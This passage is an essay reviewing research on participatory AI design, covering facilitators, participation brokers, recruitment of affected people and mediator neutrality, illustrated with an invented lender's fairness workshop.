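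The counterarguments probably helped simply because the junior was no longer the only one who disagreed. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, people went along with a wrong majority much less often if one other person disagreed with it. A junior in the Korean study similarly said that with the AI dissenting too, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out".

But the relay had other faults that could explain part of the result. Juniors had to follow the chat, write to the AI and wait up to eight messages for it to post, by which time the discussion might have moved on. One complained that the AI had made her idea sound too formal. The experiment cannot separate the effect of these problems from the effect of being ignored, and only 12 juniors used each version. A cleaner test would show seniors the same message under a human label and an AI label, as Lee and colleagues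 suggest.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an earlier paper from the same team, also found that counterarguments made participants more satisfied, especially junior members. It describes 48 people in 12 groups, the same size as the counterargument half of the later experiment. The two papers may well report on the same people, so it is safer not to count them as separate confirmations.

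A human facilitator could avoid some of the relay's problems by telling the group that a participant has raised a concern, reading it out in that person's words, and asking the credit manager to answer it before the group moves on. The lender's staff could not easily guess who raised it, because there would be six applicants instead of one junior. Lee and colleagues propose a similar step for their AI, in which each member must give a short reply before a vote, but they have not tested it.

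The counterarguments would need adjusting too. The AI challenged the majority's emerging view, which worked because the majority was also the powerful side. In a group of six applicants and two members of staff, the same program would argue against the applicants.

### From the laboratory to a fairness workshop

The income experiment resembles choosing a fairness metric, because its groups had to agree on a principle of justice and then set a number for it, much as a workshop chooses a metric and a tolerable gap. The Korean tasks are less similar, because promoting a team leader is mostly a judgement about what will work. The juniors preferred the bold option only because their instructions told them to, whereas a loan applicant's view may come from years of experience, and she might defend it much harder.

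The people differed as well. The American participants were students and local residents, all of them white, because the researchers thought race would complicate the results and require many more groups. The Koreans were 27 on average, with two and a half years of work experience, and held their ranks for a single session. Even these mild inequalities had an effect. Real inequalities are probably stronger, but they also last longer, and people who meet for two years, as the Los Angeles board did, have more time to gain confidence and allies than strangers in a 20-minute chat.

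The experiments are a reasonable guide to speaking time, since interruptions and silence work in much the same way wherever people meet. They are a much weaker guide to decisions because in the income experiment, unlike in the lender's workshop, the group's choice automatically determined what its members were paid, and everybody had the same information about the options.

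## The position of facilitators: studies of those who run participation

In the income experiment, the researchers who set the rules had no stake in which scheme a group chose. But the facilitator of a real workshop usually has an employer who cares about the outcome, and afterwards they have to give the developers something they can use.

In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people who run participation, whom they call participation brokers. A broker decides who takes part in a machine-learning project and in which tasks, and turns what the participants produce into input for the system. Ten worked at universities, five for civil society organisations, two in industry and one in government. Cooper and Zafiroglu had approached 34 people, but many in companies and government were too busy or worried about anonymity. They had also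 looked for projects that other researchers regarded as collaborative, so the interviews cover the difficulties of relatively good projects, as described by the people who ran them.

Most of the brokers had started their projects themselves, so they already thought machine learning might help before anyone else joined. Several liked to show people a working model early, because few can picture one from a description. Seeing a model makes the discussion more concrete, but it also makes it harder to conclude that no model is needed, an option Curto and Comim wanted to keep open at stage 0.

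Brokers usually invited a system's intended users, such as doctors, rather than the people it would affect, such as patients. One broker said that medicine was "nowhere near having patients participate" in developing algorithms. In lending, the equivalent would be to consult credit managers but not applicants.

The brokers found it easiest to involve people in collecting and labelling data and in testing the result. In some projects in the Global South, local experts tested the finished model and decided whether it was ready to use, which comes close to a power to block its use. Most brokers found it hardest to involve people in building the model. Some thought this mattered little because, as one put it, "once you have labelled data, you are most of the way there". If so, the labels matter a great deal, and Cooper and Zafiroglu found that the brokers kept the power to decide which categories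 existed.

### From a complaint to a data field

A model needs the same facts about everyone, in a fixed format, and people seldom describe their problems that way. One broker said it was difficult to get participants to express their concerns "correctly". Others said participants became frustrated when a conversation about their problems was narrowed to fit the formats a classifier requires.

Cooper and Zafiroglu do not follow a single complaint through this process, but an invented one shows how it might go. The seasonal worker tells the lender's workshop:

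> I told the branch in October that I'd be late in January, and they said that was fine. Then they put me down as a defaulter. I'd paid it all back by May, like I do every year.

| Step | What the record contains | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's note | "Late in winter, repaid by May. Branch agreed, then recorded a default." | That it happens every year |
| Requirement for the developers | "The model should take account of seasonal income." | The broken promise and the disputed default |
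| Data field | Seasonal income: yes / no | The reason for asking |

The new field may hurt her, even though each step looks reasonable and the developers can truthfully report that they acted on her complaint. Suppose the lender has records of 100 seasonal and 100 salaried borrowers. Thirty of the seasonal borrowers fell more than 60 days behind, but 27 of them had caught up by June. Eight of the salaried borrowers fell that far behind, and two of them caught up.

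| What counts as a default | Seasonal | Salaried |
|---|---|---|
| More than 60 days late | 30% | 8% |
| Still unpaid in June | 3% | 6% |

The seasonal worker had objected to the label, the outcome the model learns to predict, but the team added an input field instead. If the analyst keeps the 60-day rule, the model learns from that field that seasonal workers are almost four times as likely to default, and it lowers her score. Under the June rule, the same field would raise her score.

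Her complaint about the broken promise does not belong in a model, so the developers have no reason to keep it. A facilitator could pass it to the branch manager.

Some brokers asked participants whether the data reflected their interests, as well as whether the instructions were clear. This check would help in the example if somebody showed the seasonal worker the second table and not just the name of the field. Doing this takes skill, but several brokers said their organisations valued their technical abilities more than their ability to work with participants.

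Cooper and Zafiroglu recommend that brokers become more like activists by teaching people about machine learning, learning from them in return, and arguing for their interests among developers and researchers. They also recommend that brokers treat frustration, refusal and dissent as useful feedback, and help develop better ways of turning personal stories into technical changes. These aims are sensible, but the study does not compare activist brokers with others. It also includes no interviews with participants, so it does not show whether they wanted brokers to be activists.

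### One person in the room

A broker also needs people to turn up. In *When no one shows up (at first)* (2025), Munarini, an early-career researcher, describes three workshops on AI in hiring. They were meant to connect AI practitioners with young people who might face discrimination when looking for work, although the two groups met in separate sessions. Fourteen practitioners attended their session. Ten people registered for the first youth session, but only one had arrived when it was due to start.

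Munarini had not asked for names or email addresses, so that people who worry about surveillance would feel safe registering, but this meant nobody could send them a reminder. Participants were not paid, and unlike the other two workshops, this one was not part of a larger event. Three more people arrived over the next 40 minutes, but two of them had not registered, so at most two of the ten who had registered came.

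Munarini turned the exercises, which were planned for small groups, into a single conversation in which the four participants could talk at length about their own experiences. One of them later volunteered to help run the third workshop, which drew 11 people. Munarini advises other organisers to attach a workshop to a larger event and to use calendar entries or anonymous replies as reminders.

Munarini also concludes that the diversity of participants matters more than their number. The four participants differed in gender, profession and region. A conversation among four people can raise problems nobody had thought of, but it cannot show how common they are. The claim that the session went well is also the organiser's own judgement.

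The workshop also put people's experiences into a fixed format. Participants discussed an imaginary hiring tool and wrote recommendations in the form "A [person/role] should [action]", each attached to a stage of the hiring process. One recommendation was that candidates be able to do the same interview in different formats. Recommendations in this form set out what a company should do, but leave out what happened to the person who wrote them. However, Munarini had added a stage called "Question Zero", about why anyone should use AI in hiring in the first place, so a facilitator can also design a format that widens the agenda.

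Munarini recorded all of the practitioners' discussions but only the young people's final presentations, so that the young people could talk about personal matters more safely. This was considerate, but anyone who later works from the recordings will have far more of the practitioners' words than the young people's.

### The people nobody reached

People who were never invited are harder to notice than people who were invited but didn't attend. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined how 37 AI projects recruited participants and interviewed five researchers about their experiences. Researchers usually did the recruiting themselves, mostly through organisations, and tended to recruit a system's users or the people who create and label its data. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts.

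A local organisation has already earned trust that a stranger lacks, and one interviewee said that researchers are always working "in the wake of" whatever their university has done to a community. Approaching strangers often fails. Another interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits and did not get a single collaboration.

But recruiting through contacts also leaves people out. Suppose the lender asks a debt-advice charity to find six rejected applicants. The charity knows people who sought help, but not those who gave up after the refusal or borrowed from a loan shark, and even an excellent facilitator can't draw out the views of people who are absent. One interviewee made cold calls to avoid "talking to the same people with the same interests". Another left out a whole group because ethics approval and other formalities might have added years to the study, but later thought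 that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

Kim and colleagues recommend paying both participants and the organisations that help find them. They also want researchers to publish their failed attempts, which they rarely do. If the lender reported that it had invited 60 people, of whom 41 did not reply, 13 declined and 6 came, readers would learn much more than from "six applicants took part". The 13 might have declined because the meeting was on a weekday morning, or because they thought the lender would ignore them, and these reasons call for different remedies.

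Kim and colleagues chose their interviewees from researchers they already knew of, as they acknowledge, and did not interview any community groups, a weakness their study shares with the projects it describes.

### What companies want from participation

Only two of Cooper and Zafiroglu's brokers worked in industry, so their study provides little evidence about companies. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) help fill this gap in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision power. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

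Of the practitioners, 58% said they had involved stakeholders to understand their needs, and 11% to give agency to the people the system affects. While 32% said their system affected people who do not use it, only 11% had involved any of them. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public.

The survey did not directly measure how often anyone gained power over a decision, so the best indication comes from the interviews. None of the ten practitioners had set a system's objectives together with its users or the people it affects. Nearly all said that the objectives had been set by management, either their own or a customer's. Outsiders mostly came in later, when the product's purpose was no longer open to discussion, to test prototypes or check that it was easy to use.

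The figures of 26 out of 29 and 11% are not strictly comparable, because the first counts organisations that recommend something and the second counts practitioners who report it, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The practitioners had responded to an invitation that mentioned stakeholder involvement, so they were probably more interested in it than most of their colleagues. They were mainly men in Britain, and practice may differ elsewhere.

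Nearly all of the ten interviewees saw themselves as mediators between their company and people outside it. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about the bad press. The same person described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". An employee in this position can run a fair meeting and still have to choose between reporting what participants said and pleasing their managers.

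### Researchers as partners

University researchers are freer than company employees to share control, but few seem to. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) reviewed 26 papers on participatory AI and social justice. In these papers, researchers usually had the central role, as facilitators or experts. In four, they and the community were equal partners. Ten of the 26 papers mainly offer theory or methods, so four out of 16 is a fairer proportion.

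Lupetti and colleagues searched for papers with "justice" in the abstract and found that they rarely dealt with the power dynamics of the partnerships they described, including the researchers' own position. One would expect these researchers to pay more attention to power than most. Eight papers included a positionality statement, in which researchers describe their own background and how it may affect the work. Only one project brought in professional facilitators from a private company.

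One of the four partnerships concerned "smart" streetlights in San Diego. A researcher sat on the steering committee of a community coalition, and coalition members contributed to the research. They built mock-ups of things the city might do with data from the lights. The coalition valued these more as a way to get residents interested in how the city was using the data than as product ideas.

Lupetti and colleagues admire researchers who belong to the communities they study and work as activists. They also warn that this work takes a lot of time and emotional effort and is hard to continue once funding ends. They therefore recommend lasting alliances with community leaders and activist groups, so that a project does not depend on one researcher's circumstances.

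Researchers disagree about whether they are participants. In interviews for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025), one researcher who builds tools with farmers considered himself a participant because his ideas and values affect the final product. Another, who works with online communities such as Wikipedia's, thought that building a system does not by itself make a researcher a participant. The first view seems more candid, and it is awkward for anyone who claims to be neutral.

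### Can a facilitator be neutral?

Facilitators are usually expected to lead the process and stay out of the content. *Are they doing what they are supposed to do?* (2013), a study of facilitators, describes them as impartial guides who should be credible to every member of the group. It adds that they keep the power to frame the issues and the discussion, which makes impartiality difficult. Suppose a lender's credit manager has talked for 20 of the first 30 minutes. The facilitator affects the balance whether she lets him continue, which benefits the lender, or calls on an applicant, which benefits the applicants.

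In *The myth of neutrality*, an article for the International Association of Facilitators, Humber (2025) says she keeps her opinions on content to herself but is "never neutral on process". Two practitioners point out in *Opening the black box* that without a facilitator, the power dynamics of the wider world would still be present, with nobody to interrupt them.

Some facilitators prefer to call themselves multipartial. According to Everyday Democracy's *Multipartial Facilitation Overview* (2026), they pay particular attention to experiences that a discussion might otherwise leave out. They also watch for dominant narratives, which are stories that support the goals and beliefs of people with power. In the workshop, "people who pay late are bad risks" would be a dominant narrative. *Deliberation and democracy*, a study of two community projects, describes facilitators who may spend extra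 time with some participants or coach them. These facilitators see themselves as working for everyone the outcome affects, whereas Cooper and Zafiroglu's activist takes the participants' side.

Mediators have argued for more than 40 years about whether they should be neutral. Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, argued that a mediator in an environmental dispute should care whether the settlement is fair, including to people who are not part of the negotiations. Opponents object that nobody can predict what a mediator with such aims will do. Stulberg (2012) defends neutrality on the grounds that it distinguishes a mediator from "a bully or a philosopher king".

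Susskind also values neutrality. In a later passage reproduced on the Kluwer Mediation Blog (2018), he calls it "central to the value we add" because it earns trust. The two positions are compatible, since a mediator can favour neither party and still object to an agreement that burdens people who are absent.

Trust matters in the lender's workshop because the lender has to carry out the result. If the credit manager can tell the board that the chair was on the applicants' side, the board has an easy excuse to ignore what the participants agreed. A chair who openly takes the applicants' side may also harm them. The randomly assigned discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe strongly influenced what their meetings concluded, and a well-meaning activist in the chair could do the same. She would also have to decide what the affected group wants. In Los Angeles, the community board disagreed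 about whether to help people early or to put the worst-off first, so a facilitator on the side of homeless people would have had to choose between those two aims.

On the other hand, a chair who does little may lose the applicants' trust while winning the lender's. Barbieri (2023), writing about disputes between communities and development projects, argues that Western principles of mediation need strengthening to produce fair outcomes when power is so unequal. The same is probably true of mediation between a rejected applicant and a lender.

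The best compromise is probably a chair who takes no position on which metric to use but commits openly to rules of discussion, such as that nobody speaks twice until everyone who wants to has spoken once. In most meetings this rule would help the applicants, but it would also protect the credit manager if six angry people tried to shout him down. The lender can read the rule in advance and object to it, which it cannot do with a facilitator's private sympathies.

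An independent adviser can then argue for the applicants. In the University of Utah's *Fireside Q&A with Professor Larry Susskind*, Susskind says that facilitators must understand the subject but need not be technical experts, since specialists can join the mediation team or advise it. Specialists who advise everyone still have to be fair to the lender, so the applicants may want one of their own. A small project may be able to afford only one person for both jobs, and that person should at least tell the participants when they are chairing and when they are advising.

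### Money, records and reasons

Good rules help little if the lender can replace a facilitator who applies them. To prevent this, the lender could pay a fixed sum in advance to a foundation or a regulator, which would hire someone both sides accept. Neither side could then dismiss the facilitator on its own. For public systems, the purchase could include the facilitator's budget. *The urban right to AI* calls for participation when a city commissions or buys a system, as well as once it is in use.

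This would remove the most obvious pressure, but foundations and academics have aims too. Some of the researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed needed technical results for their careers, and one asked how much time to spend on social projects that might not use their technical skills. Independence also requires funding. Munarini had no company to please but had no money to pay participants.

*The urban right to AI* warns that organisations can also pick out the contributions they like while keeping control of the agenda. This is easier if only they write the record. If the lender and the applicants kept the record jointly, the seasonal worker's own words would stay beside the requirement and the data field, and she could reject a translation that missed her point. A branch manager who remembers the call in October could recognise her even if the record left out her name, so participants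 should be able to decide at the end of each meeting what stays in.

The organisation could also publish its reasons for rejecting advice. Kallina and colleagues propose something similar for the start of a project, a compulsory impact assessment that reports how the developers and the affected communities agreed on the system's objective. Extending this to later decisions might produce an entry like this one:

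> The applicants advised us to count a loan as defaulted only if it is still unpaid in June. The head of credit risk rejected this because waiting until June would delay the model by five months.

An adviser could reply that the model learns from old loans, for which June has already passed. The lender would then have to find a better reason or change the label, or people would see that it had done neither. If the lender kept its reason to itself, nobody could point out the mistake. A more careful lender might write only "not commercially viable" beside every rejected proposal, so the applicants would also need someone with the authority to demand the figures.
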